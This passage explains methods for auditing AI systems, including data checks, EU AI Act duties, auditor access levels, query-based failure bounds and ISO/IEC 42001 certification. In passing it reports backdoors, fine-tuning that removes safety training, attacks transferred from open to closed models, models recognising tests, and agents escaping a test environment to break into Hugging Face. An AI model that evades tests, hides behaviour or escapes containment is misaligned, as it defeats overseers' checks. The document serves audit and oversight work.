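older applicants whom recruiters invited, and so about 1,440 older applicants in total. A proportional test set would need 36,000 applications to include that many. It is usually cheaper to collect extra test cases from small groups, report each group's error rate separately, and weight the groups by their real shares when calculating an overall figure.

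The result also depends on which population the auditor compares the data with. If the company's advertisements seldom reached older workers, its data could match its past applicants and still under-represent older people who are qualified for the job.

Mahari and colleagues made a comparison of this kind for languages. Their score for country k is

S_k = Σ_l (p_kl × n_l),

where p_kl is the share of the country's people who speak language l, and n_l is the number of datasets that contain it. If 60% of people speak a language found in 100 datasets and 50% speak one found in 4, the country scores 0.6 × 100 + 0.5 × 4 = 62. English-speaking and Western European countries had the best coverage, and countries in Asia, Africa and South America had little or none. The score is a rough guide, since a dataset with ten sentences of Swahili adds as much to it as one with a million.

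### Label errors

To estimate how many labels are wrong, the auditor draws a random sample and asks people to label it again without seeing the original labels. If 20 of 400 labels turn out to be wrong, the estimated error rate is 5%, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 7%. In 50,000 records, that would mean between 1,500 and 3,500 wrong labels.

When errors are rare, most label checking only confirms correct labels. Northcutt and colleagues, in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), used an algorithm called confident learning to choose which labels to check. It flags an example if a trained model assigns a high probability to a class other than its label. People then reviewed the flagged examples. The researchers estimated that, on average, at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across ten popular test sets. The estimate is a minimum because the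 algorithm can miss errors.

Label errors at this rate limit which accuracy thresholds make sense. On a test with 3.3% wrong labels, a model that answered every question correctly would score 96.7% and fail a 97% requirement. The errors mattered less for comparing models, because the models' rankings on the benchmarks stayed the same after the researchers removed or corrected the wrong labels. The EU has since included label quality in its AI Act, adopted in 2024.

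The auditor also has to decide what counts as an error in the hiring data. Company emails can show whether a recruiter invited an applicant, but two experienced recruiters might disagree about whether the applicant deserved an invitation.

### Duplicates and leaked test data

Duplicates give some records extra weight in training. Duplicates also inflate the test score if one copy is in the training data and another is in the test data. Exact copies are easy to find with a hash function, which turns each file into a short code that is the same for identical files. To find near-duplicates, such as a CV with a new date, an auditor might calculate the share of five-word sequences that two documents have in common.

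The same person may have applied to the hiring company several times. If the developers split the data by application instead of by person, some test CVs will be almost identical to training CVs. Suppose such cases make up 10% of the test, and the tool is right on 98% of them and on 80% of the rest. Its score is 0.1 × 98% + 0.9 × 80% = 81.8%. It would pass a threshold of 81%, although it is right on only 80% of new applicants.

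CommonPool's curators removed images that also appeared in their evaluation sets. This is good practice, but it cannot prevent overlap with tests later created from the same web pages.

### Recording the gaps

Galdon Clavell's checklist includes a table with rows for impact assessments, permissions to reuse data, data-sharing agreements and ethics approvals. The auditor links to each document or explains why it is missing. Readers can then tell a check that found no problem from one that the auditor could not carry out. The checklist also covers whether the developer keeps a sample of the training data for audits. Without that sample, a later auditor may not be able to repeat the checks.

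Balcells Obeso and colleagues found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026) that data can pass a safety screen and still harm a model's behaviour, so even a complete record of the training data has limits.

### Personal data in a web-scale collection

CommonPool contains 12.8 billion images, too many for any team to inspect by hand. In April 2025 Hong and colleagues downloaded a random 0.1% of it, or 12.8 million samples, to estimate how much personal information the whole collection contains. About a fifth of the links no longer worked.

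The researchers searched text extracted from the images for words such as "resume" to find CVs. This produced 3,634 downloadable images, of which 805 showed legible documents that did not look fake. For 168 of these, they found a person online who matched the CV on at least three details, such as job title, city and university. Multiplying by 1,000 gives an estimated 168,000 such images in the full collection, with a 95% interval from 136,000 to 200,000.

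Hong and colleagues also tested CommonPool's download script, which blurs any face that a detection program has found. They ran a second detector, Amazon Rekognition, on 100,000 random images. It found a face in 1,445 images where the first program had found none, and the researchers confirmed a human face in 854 of these. That is 0.854% of the sample, equivalent to about 109 million images in the full collection, with an interval from 100 million to 119 million. Most of these faces were small and of low quality. Images that both detectors missed would add to the total.

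The sample also contained credit cards, passports and children's birth certificates. The software for finding personal details in text raised many false alarms, so the researchers checked its results by hand. Their text searches focused on English, and they present their figures as lower bounds.

This audit establishes that CommonPool contains personal data, since the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies even to data about one identifiable person. It is harder to say whether a particular use is lawful, because that depends on who uses the data, where and for what purpose. The face-blurring result is easier to act on, since curators could switch to a better detector. CommonPool's curators had compared the two programs and found that Rekognition detected 93.75% of faces and theirs detected 90.53%.

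The dataset LAION-5B went offline in December 2023 after an audit by the researcher David Thiel found links to child sexual abuse material in it. In August 2024 its developers released a version without the detected links. By then companies had trained image generators such as Stable Diffusion on parts of LAION-5B, and correcting the dataset did not change those models.

### When the developer withholds the data

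Many developers of commercial models don't let outsiders see their training data. An auditor can instead read whatever the developer has published or try to infer the data's contents from the model's behaviour.

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using an official template. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) presents a way to grade these summaries. An evaluator scores up to 242 items as sufficient (1), partly sufficient (0.5) or insufficient (0), and weights each score by the item's importance. Averages of these scores become two letter grades, one for transparency and one for usefulness to people who want to exercise their rights.

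By December 2026, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a public tracker that uses this method, listed 80 summaries and 46 models that appeared to need one but had none. Apertus, an open model from Switzerland, received an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received a C+ and a D+, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a C and a D+. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) explains some of the low marks. Most providers said they used common datasets such as Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without specifying the version. None listed the websites they crawled themselves, although the template calls for them.

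The grades apply to the documents, not the data. Without access to the data, an evaluator can check whether a summary is clear and complete, but can do little to check whether it is true. California has a similar disclosure law, and the first filings by OpenAI and Anthropic also gave only broad descriptions, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026). *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) argues that such laws leave the practices, standards and reasons behind a dataset hidden. That seems right for audit purposes, because a list of sources would not show how a developer labelled or filtered the records.

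The other approach, membership inference, tests whether a particular document was in the training data. A model usually predicts text from its training data slightly better than similar text from elsewhere, so the auditor compares the model's prediction error on that document with its error on documents known not to be in the training data.

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) measured how well these tests work on OLMo 2, a language model with public training data. The evidence was much stronger for short posts from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange than for long documents, provided that the comparison posts came from the same domain. Works that appeared four to eight times in the training data could be tested, but otherwise the error rate was too high to support an accusation about an individual document. Poorly chosen comparison documents can also produce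 a false signal, since a model may predict them worse only because they cover a different subject.

Suppose a publisher tests 1,000 articles, 100 of which the developer used for training. A test that detects 30% of the used articles and wrongly flags 5% of the others would flag 30 used articles and 45 unused ones, so most of the accusations would be false. The publisher also would not know the 5% figure. *RepoMark* (2025) points out that researchers set the thresholds for these tests using examples they already know were or were not in the training data, and that auditors of real models lack such examples.

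*Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) concludes that a positive score on a membership inference test cannot prove that a developer used one exact record, because the model may have trained on a close copy. *Difficulty Calibration Across Time for Membership Inference in Diffusion Models* (2026) warns that a negative result does not prove that the developer left a document out. These tests can support a suspicion about a specific source, especially one with many documents or repeated copies. They can't reveal the full dataset, so they can't replace checking its make-up or labels.

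### What Article 10 and ISO/IEC 5259 require

Article 10 of the EU AI Act makes several steps of a data audit relevant to legal compliance for high-risk systems, which include many hiring tools. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) quotes its main requirement, that developers manage their training, validation and testing data in ways "appropriate for the intended purpose" of the system. They must consider how they collected the data, where it came from and, for personal data, the original purpose of collection. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) notes that Article 10 also applies to non-personal data.

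Recital 67, an explanatory passage in the Act, calls for datasets and labels that suit the system's purpose, are "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", contain no errors or gaps (quoted in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, 2026). An auditor can collect evidence on each of these qualities, but the recital does not specify how much of each is enough.

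| Requirement | Evidence for the hiring tool | Left to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | Jobs and years that the applications cover | How old or different an application may be |
| Sufficiently representative | Each group's share and number of test cases | Which groups to compare, and how large a gap is acceptable |
| Free of errors, as far as possible | Error rate in a rechecked sample | What rate is acceptable, and how much effort to spend on reducing it |
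| Complete | Missing fields, years and groups | Which gaps matter for the purpose |

Small differences in the wording of a data requirement can change what counts as a violation. A table in *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* (2026), a study of people who work with data quality, condenses one of the Article 10 duties to "Datasets shall be error-free", which would make a single wrong label a violation. The qualification "to the best extent possible" avoids this absurd result, but it also means that two auditors could accept different error rates. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), discussing a draft of the Act, similarly criticises the phrase "sufficiently representative" for weakening developers' duty to deal with gaps in representation.

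*Regulating AI Agents* argues that Article 10 is written for a finite dataset that developers can check before release. An AI agent that keeps learning may collect much of its data after release, and an audit of the original dataset would miss that data.

According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 and delayed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amendments also extend the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. This could ease the conflict between protecting privacy and checking fairness.

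ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish the ISO/IEC 5259 series, which covers data quality for analytics and machine learning in more detail. According to the introduction to Part 1 (ISO/IEC, 2024), Part 2 contains a data quality model, measures of data quality and guidance on reporting them. Part 3 sets requirements for managing data quality, and Part 5 covers oversight by an organisation's governing body.

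The series helps auditors use the same terms and measures, but it leaves much of the choice to the organisation. According to AI Standards Hub, organisations can use Part 2 to select the measures that meet their own requirements. ISO/IEC (2024) states that Part 3 "does not define a detailed process, methods or metrics". One hiring company might therefore accept 2% wrong labels and another 8%, and an auditor would have to judge whether each company's limit was justified.

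## How a model is audited

Even with complete records of the training data, an auditor can't tell what the model learned from it. The auditor has to test the model itself, and the choice of tests depends on how much access the developer gives.

### Seven levels of access

Koshiyama and colleagues rank an auditor's access in seven levels. Each level adds to what the auditor had at the level before.

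| Level | What the auditor has | Tests that become possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Process | Checklists about the development process, but no use of the model | None on the model itself |
| 2. Model | Can send inputs and see outputs | Which inputs affect the output most; inputs designed to fool the model |
| 3. Input data | The real inputs from training and validation | Selection rates by group; membership inference; a simple model that imitates the real one |
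| 4. Outcomes | The correct answers for those inputs | Error rates by group; accuracy of explanations; changes over time; model inversion |
| 5. Parameter control | Can adjust the parameters, without knowing the model's type or objective | Stability of the predictions, explanations and bias measures |
| 6. Learning goal | The objective function and training procedure | Retraining; stress tests; the trade-off between bias and error |
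| 7. White box | Everything the developer knows | Review of how developers chose, validated and secured the model |

At level 1, an auditor of the hiring tool could confirm that the company has a bias test on file but could not repeat it. At level 2, the auditor could submit the same invented CV with and without a two-year gap and compare the scores. Invented CVs may not resemble those of real applicants, so the auditor needs the real applications from level 3 to calculate a meaningful impact ratio. Level 4 adds the recruiters' decisions, which are needed for the earlier comparison of how often the tool rejects older and younger applicants whom recruiters had invited.

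An auditor at level 5 can change the parameters slightly and see whether the same people still get invitations. If many decisions flip, the ranking of those applicants was close to arbitrary. At level 6, the auditor can retrain the tool without postcodes and measure how much less accurate it becomes. At level 7, the auditor can also examine the models the developers rejected and their reasons for rejecting them.

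Koshiyama and colleagues give a typical application for each level, from sales forecasting at level 1 to self-driving vehicles at level 7. They put recruitment at level 3, which seems too low, since an auditor at that level does not have the outcomes and so cannot check for unequal error rates. They consider level 7 more suitable for internal auditors, because it may require agreements on confidentiality, intellectual property and data sharing.

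Real access doesn't always follow this order. OpenAI has let customers fine-tune its GPT-3.5 model through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software use the model. An auditor with that access could alter the model, as at level 5, without having seen the training data. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) uses a classification that fits such cases better. Black-box access allows only queries, grey-box access adds some internal information, and white-box access covers all the model's internals and allows fine-tuning. The paper treats access to code, documents, training data and internal test results as a separate kind, "outside-the-box" access, which an auditor may have with or without the others.

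### The case against relying on queries

Casper and colleagues argue that querying a model isn't enough for a rigorous audit. A model accepts too many possible inputs to try them all, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. They tend to miss failures that ordinary tests don't trigger, such as a backdoor, where a hidden phrase switches on unwanted behaviour.

White-box access makes the search for failures more efficient. An auditor can compute the gradient, which shows how a small change to each part of the input would change the output, and use it to find inputs that cause a failure instead of trying inputs at random. Researchers developed some of the most effective attacks on closed models by using this method on an open model, then found that the attacks also worked on the closed one.

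Queries also test a product as a whole, so a strong part can mask a weak one. SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risks, found an example shortly before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), every version with the full production safeguards refused SecureBio's requests for help with evading screening. But OpenAI had also supplied an early version without the separate biological filters, and it rarely refused. An auditor with access only to the production version would have missed this weakness. After SecureBio reported it, OpenAI provided an updated version that refused every request even without the filters.

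Casper and colleagues also argue that access to a model's internals can provide stronger evidence that a fault is absent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot changes its answers to please conservative or liberal users. By querying the chatbot, the auditor can only collect examples in which it doesn't. With access to the model's activations, the intermediate values that a neural network computes between input and output, the auditor can train a classifier to predict the user's politics from them. If the classifier fails, the model probably doesn't encode the user's politics. That failure is stronger evidence than a list of good answers, but it isn't conclusive, because a better classifier might succeed.

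Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that a developer has suppressed but not removed. Researchers have undone much of the safety training in large language models by fine-tuning them on a few harmful examples. Outside-the-box access also helps with fine-tuning, because good settings can take weeks or months to find and the developer already has them.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for black-box access as a minimum, because queries give evidence about the actual system, work on any type of model and show how the model would behave in practice. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' position, since an auditor who has read the code but never run the model would also know too little.

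Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much extra access helps an auditor. In one experiment they trained 1,650 small classifiers and tried to estimate the gap between each one's average predictions for two groups. Raising the number of queries, within a range of 4 to 100, generally cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the auditor had enough computing power to use them. Access to the classifiers' internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The classifiers had five inputs each, so these figures may not apply to commercial systems. Internal access added less because the gap is a difference between average outputs, which the auditor can already see, and that reason should apply to commercial systems too.

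Internals mattered more in an experiment on detecting lies told by four open language models. Goyal and colleagues scored each detector by the chance that it would rate a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On average, detectors without access to the model's internal layers scored 0.90 after training on 3,000 replies. With access to one internal layer, they scored 0.92 after 100 replies and 0.98 after 3,000. But the score of detectors with full access and all the data fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lie that were not in their training data. Access to internals was also decisive for detecting developers who deliberately deceive an auditor.

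Whether querying a model is enough depends on the claim being audited. Queries can support a claim about selection rates if the auditor has realistic applications to submit, but they are poor evidence that a model has no hidden failures.

### Why developers limit access

Deeper access creates risks and extra work for a developer. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) explain that even the word probabilities a model returns can reveal details of its size and architecture. An evaluator who can fine-tune a model and study its safety filters learns how to get round them, and a leak of that knowledge would help attackers. Evaluators who work for several companies may carry know-how from one to another. Supervising evaluators also takes staff time.

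Some companies have also disputed that auditors need more access. While lobbying the EU over the AI Act in 2021, Google said there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to its source code, such as input and output testing. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

They think that developers can reduce the risk of leaks to about the level they already accept from their own staff, and suggest several ways to do it:

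- The auditor runs white-box tests through an API, while the parameters stay on the developer's servers.
- The auditor designs tests on a mock model with full access, and the developer then runs them on the real one.
- The auditor works in a secure room at the developer's offices, much as nuclear inspectors visit the plants they inspect.
- Contracts and laws impose confidentiality and forbid conflicts of interest, as they do for financial auditors.

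The API is hard to build because an auditor could use some combinations of permitted results to reconstruct the parameters. Casper and colleagues therefore want a process for settling disputes over particular requests. They also note that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since AI companies regularly recruit from one another.

Charnock and colleagues add time to the things that an auditor needs. Two outside testers, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. To make access easier to negotiate, Charnock and colleagues propose three standard packages:

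| Level | Access | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries and minimal information | Minor updates, or new models with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Some internals and substantial information | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | Full internals and comprehensive information | Step changes in capability, or a release that depends on the result |

They match these levels to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define what that means in practice. This is their own reading of the code and doesn't bind any developer. Brundage and colleagues describe outside access to internals, source code and training data as highly limited, although government institutes in the US and UK and two non-profits, METR and Apollo Research, have had deeper access in some tests.

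An inquiry in 2026, after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, had much tighter limits. According to Goyal and colleagues, the only outside investigators were three researchers, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

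In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI offered more access by letting outside evaluators work inside the companies. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic promises access "comparable to an employee's" and says that it and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. It also acknowledges that no standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it. A letter backed by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton set out conditions for such arrangements, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026).

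Publication soon became a point of dispute. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them editorial independence. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), which relies on unnamed sources, reports that both companies nevertheless sought significant control over what evaluators publish. The companies also discussed having employees watch the evaluators work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at a rival at the same time. Reuters adds that information about a model's risks can overlap with what a company considers a trade secret. Customers and regulators have only the auditor's report to rely on, so an auditor's access gives them little assurance if the auditor cannot report on it.

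### What a sample of queries can prove

Many outside auditors will still have only queries, and a large sample of them can support a precise claim. Suppose a model fails on a share p of inputs. If an auditor draws n inputs independently, the chance that all n answers are free of failures is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

The auditor looks for the failure rate at which so clean a result would be unlikely, with a probability of only 5%:

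(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n queries without a failure.

If 300 queries produce no failures, the auditor can rule out a failure rate above about 1%. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 queries without a failure. A single failure among them raises the upper bound to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of queries, so the auditor would need about 47,000 queries with no more than that one failure to support the same claim. Even a rate of 1 in 10,000 can be too high for a widely used product, because at a million queries a day it means 100 failures a day.

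The calculation assumes that the queries are independent. If the auditor writes 300 prompts and rewords each one a hundred times, the 30,000 queries may provide little more evidence than 300 independent ones. It also assumes that the auditor recognises every failure. If an automatic grader catches only half of the failures, the bound doubles to 6/n.

The most important limit is that the bound applies only to inputs like those in the sample. If an auditor tests the hiring tool on 30,000 English CVs from last year, the result doesn't show how it handles CVs in Spanish. Suppose the tool also has a flaw that makes it invite anyone whose CV contains a particular odd phrase, found in one real CV in ten million. The chance that the phrase appears in the sample is about 0.3%, so the tool will almost certainly pass. The bound is correct, because the flaw is rare among last year's applicants. But once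 the phrase circulates online, thousands of people may use it.

Casper and colleagues point out that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. Here the assumption is that future inputs will resemble past ones, which is unsafe when people are looking for inputs that make the model fail. But partial access to the model's internals can make sampling more efficient. If the model returns the probability of each word, an auditor can directly calculate that a particular bad answer to a prompt has a 1-in-10,000 chance, instead of sending the prompt thousands of times.

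### When the audited model differs from the model in use

The bound also assumes that the model stays the same. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in September 2026, later in the same month as GPT-6 Astra, according to its *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*. By 7 October the company had published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a new safety report for an update to both models. An audit of the launch versions would have needed review within weeks.

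A model can change during an audit. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, gave OpenAI its first findings on 30 October, received updated versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. SecureBio had prompted the changes, which improved the model, but its results from the first week no longer applied to the product.

Two products that run on the same model can also behave differently, because the company that builds each one chooses its standing instructions, its filters and the tools that the model can use. OpenAI offers GPT-6.2 Astra through ChatGPT Work, its coding agent Codex and its API, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. An auditor who tests only how the model answers questions in a chat learns little about what it does when it can edit files. If the hiring company replaced its tool with a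 language model and then gave that model web search, the model might find an applicant's photograph or age, neither of which was in the CVs that the auditor used. An audit report should therefore name the version, the settings and the tools that the auditor tested.

Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, found more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, released about two months earlier. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the commentator Mowshowitz writes that the earlier model was already highly aware of being tested, sometimes without saying so, and expects later models to always be aware unless OpenAI changes course.

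A model that recognises a test may not behave differently in it, but if it does, the test queries are no longer a fair sample of real use. Suppose a model recognises 90% of an auditor's 30,000 queries as tests and takes special care with those. Only the other 3,000 show how it normally behaves, so the bound rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. The auditor usually can't tell which queries the model failed to recognise, or whether there were any.

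More realistic tests may help. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an attempt to forecast misbehaviour by simulating deployment with the company's internal Codex traffic. Outside auditors would need access to similar records to do the same.

### Continuous auditing

Continuous auditing, which accountants have discussed since 1989, is a response to changing systems. Software checks a system automatically against criteria set in advance, as events happen or soon afterwards, and reports exceptions to a human auditor. For the hiring tool, the software might recalculate the impact ratio every week and rerun a fixed set of tests whenever someone changes the model or its settings. Because the weekly figures come from real applications, they avoid some of the problems with artificial tests. They still cannot show every error, since nobody learns how a rejected applicant would have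 done in the job.

The auditor also has to choose how much data to use for each check. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply each week, and the tool invites 20% of each group in the long run. The weekly impact ratio would fall below 0.8 by chance in about four weeks out of ten. A ratio calculated over a year would almost never fall that low by chance, but it could take months to reveal a new fault.

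In 2022, few published methods suited continuous auditing. Researchers scored 35 AI auditing frameworks and tools on six features of continuous auditing and rated seven as highly suitable, ten as moderately suitable and 18 as having low or uncertain suitability. They found regular repetition least often. One of the suitable tools was Fairlearn, an open-source toolkit for measuring and reducing unfairness. The scoring was generous because two of the six features, data collection and criteria set in advance, belong to any audit. The researchers found no work intended to connect continuous auditing with AI.

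The researchers also saw a problem with automating the audit, because somebody then has to audit the auditing software. They recommended keeping that software simple and transparent. They expected internal auditors to benefit most from automation, because continuous auditing requires continuous access.

By December 2026 the leading developers had adopted parts of the idea. OpenAI publishes new test results with some model updates, but it chooses the tests and runs many of them itself. Anthropic's embedded evaluators are meant to follow models during training and report incidents. That would give outsiders a form of continuous access, although Anthropic says many details are still undecided.

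## How the development process is audited

Testing a model shows how it behaved on certain inputs. An auditor has to examine the development process to find out who approved the release, whether anyone acted on a bad result, or what the developers rewarded during training. The evidence is mainly documents, records and interviews. An organisation's own staff can audit the process behind one product, or an outside certifier can audit how the organisation manages all its AI work.

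### An internal audit, stage by stage

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020), written mostly by people at Google, sets out an internal audit that runs alongside development and ends before launch. The researchers found no formal, universal standards to audit against, so the auditors use the organisation's own ethical principles as criteria. The audit has five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. An artifact is any document or record from the development work.

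One example is a fictional photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles. The consulting firm building the smile detector has adopted five principles: transparency, fairness, safety, accountability and privacy.

In the scoping stage, the product team gives the auditors its requirements for the booth and a statement of the firm's principles. The auditors write an ethical review of the intended use and a social impact assessment, which describes whom the system might harm and how badly. They do little work on the detector itself at this stage. The worst outcome seems to be that some customers leave annoyed or can't use the booth. Raji and colleagues want independent experts and members of marginalised groups to take part in the ethical review, since developers may not notice their own assumptions.

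Mapping produces a stakeholder map, which records who worked on the detector and what each person did, and an overview of how the detector's parts fit together. The auditors also review the existing design records, interview the developers and write up what they learn. They begin a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), a safety engineering method that lists the ways a design could fail and the consequences of each failure. For example, the booth might not take a photo for some autistic customers, or for people from cultures where people are expected to look serious in formal photographs.

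The interviews can also reveal decisions that a performance figure doesn't show. If the developers made the detector cautious, so that it seldom reports a smile when a customer isn't smiling, it will also miss more faint smiles. Raji and colleagues regard this kind of choice as a question of values, which nobody can settle without knowing what the organisation cares about.

During artifact collection, the auditors work through a checklist of documents the team should have produced. These include a datasheet for the training data and a model card, which briefly describes a model's intended uses and its performance for different groups. If a document is missing, the auditors can write it themselves or make the team write it.

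The booth's developers used CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs. The example datasheet lists the people in it as 58.1% female and 42% male, 77.8% aged 45 or under, and 85.8% darker-skinned and 14.2% lighter-skinned. The skin-tone figures are probably reversed, because most of the celebrities in CelebA have lighter skin. An auditor would notice this by comparing the datasheet with a few hundred of the photographs, but not by only checking that a datasheet exists.

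In the testing stage, the auditors use the list of possible failures to choose inputs that might make the detector fail. They record the results and draw up an ethical risk analysis chart, which rates each risk as high, mid or low by its likelihood and severity. In the example, the detector works less well for some underrepresented groups, which threatens the fairness principle. The booth also handles images of faces, which puts privacy at risk.

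In the reflection stage, the auditors compare these results with the principles and update the risk analysis. They then write a remediation plan with the engineers. For the booth, the plan might be to retrain the detector on more varied faces, leave the automatic trigger off unless the customer turns it on, and tell customers how the company stores their photographs. Finally, the auditors gather the records in an algorithmic design history file and condense it into a summary report. If the steel-plate model had had such a file, a reader could have found out who removed the records from the test data and why.

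The process doesn't define what counts as a pass. Suppose the retrained detector catches 96% of smiles from customers aged 45 or under and 90% of smiles from older ones. Raji and colleagues expect engineers to ask how close to parity is close enough, and they suggest that ethics could borrow the idea of a tolerable risk from safety engineering, but they don't propose a figure. Two firms could therefore follow all five stages with the same detector and disagree about whether to release it.

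The paper acknowledges that internal auditors share an interest with the organisation they examine and may end up protecting its reputation. It also notes that in aviation, finance and pharmaceuticals, internal audits are only one part of a wider system of checks. Both of the paper's example projects are invented, so it contains no evidence that the five stages catch more faults than ordinary testing.

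### Certifying a management system

An outside certifier usually audits the organisation rather than a single product. The main standard for this is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, which sets requirements for an AI management system. ISO (2025) defines such a system as the connected elements an organisation uses to set policies and objectives for providing, developing or using AI, and to establish processes for achieving them.

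LRQA's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Audit process*, a certification firm's guide for its clients, lists what its auditors usually need to see. For the hiring company, the main items would be:

- a policy and objectives for its use of AI, and a definition of which activities the management system covers
- an assessment of the risks, including those specific to AI, and a plan for dealing with them
- a statement of applicability, which lists the controls the company has chosen from the standard and elsewhere
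- named people in the key roles
- plans for measuring how well the system works
- records of internal audits and of reviews by senior management

A control is a measure that reduces a risk, such as a rule that a second person must approve any update to the hiring tool.

The certifier audits in two stages. Stage 1 is mostly a review of documents and usually takes LRQA two days. The auditor also interviews senior managers, checks that the chosen controls fit the risks, and plans the next visit. In stage 2, the auditors check whether staff do what the documents describe. They observe work, read records and interview people. For example, an auditor might ask one of the hiring tool's developers who approved the latest update, then compare the answer with the approval record and follow up on any mismatch.

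Nobody can read every record, so auditors take samples. Suppose the company updated its tool 60 times last year and skipped its own approval rule for six of the updates. If the auditor picks 8 of the 60 at random, the chance of missing all six is

C(54, 8) / C(60, 8) ≈ 0.41,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k records from n. With a sample of 20, the chance falls to about 8%. The general standard for certifiers calls for "appropriate sampling" without fixing a number, according to NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist in which India's accreditation board reproduces the rules. It does require the audit report to include a disclaimer about sampling. LRQA likewise warns clients that an audit without findings doesn't necessarily mean there are no problems.

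LRQA grades audit findings as major or minor nonconformities. A major nonconformity is a missing or failed part of the management system, or a situation that raises significant doubt about whether the organisation can meet its commitments. It delays the certificate until a follow-up audit. A minor nonconformity is a weakness that hasn't yet done significant damage, and the client only needs to propose a correction. If the hiring company had never carried out an internal audit, that would probably be a major nonconformity, while one lost approval form would probably be minor.

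A certificate lasts three years, with a surveillance audit at least once a year. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*, these later audits take a third as long as the first, and auditors often sample the controls instead of checking them all. LRQA normally visits every six months, but a company that updates its tool every week would still release about 25 versions between visits.

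### Rules for the certifiers

National accreditation bodies such as NABCB check the certifiers. By March 2026, the British certifier BSI had accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 from bodies in North America, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands (BSI, 2026). Since July 2025, accreditation bodies have been able to judge certifiers against ISO/IEC 42006, a standard written for ISO/IEC 42001 audits.

Under ISO/IEC 42006, each auditor needs an education equivalent to university level, at least four years of practical work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year of work related to AI systems. They also need 24 hours of relevant training and some supervised auditing experience. The team as a whole must be able to trace signs of an incident that seriously harmed people back to the responsible part of the management system. One year of work with AI is a modest requirement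 for that task, though a team can divide the technical knowledge among its members.

The certifier may not advise clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It also may not carry out their internal audits, even under another name such as "inspection". Auditors may point out an opportunity for improvement but not recommend a specific solution. These rules are much stricter than the definition by Koshiyama and colleagues, which counts repairs as part of an audit. Under them, a certifier could not write the photo booth's remediation plan with the engineers, as Raji and colleagues' internal auditors do.

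The standard also requires the certifier to ask, before the audit, whether the client will withhold anything confidential, such as source code, raw data or records of how well the controls work. The certifier then decides whether it can audit the management system properly without that material. If it can't, the audit cannot go ahead until the client grants access. However, the certifier only has to see enough to judge the management system, which may be far less than a tester needs to judge a model.

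### What a certificate leaves out

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is not evidence that any particular model is accurate, fair, robust or safe. ISO/IEC 42006 requires the certificate to state that it doesn't authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. The company is also not allowed to put the certifier's mark on a product. NABCB's checklist notes that a certification audit "is not a legal compliance audit".

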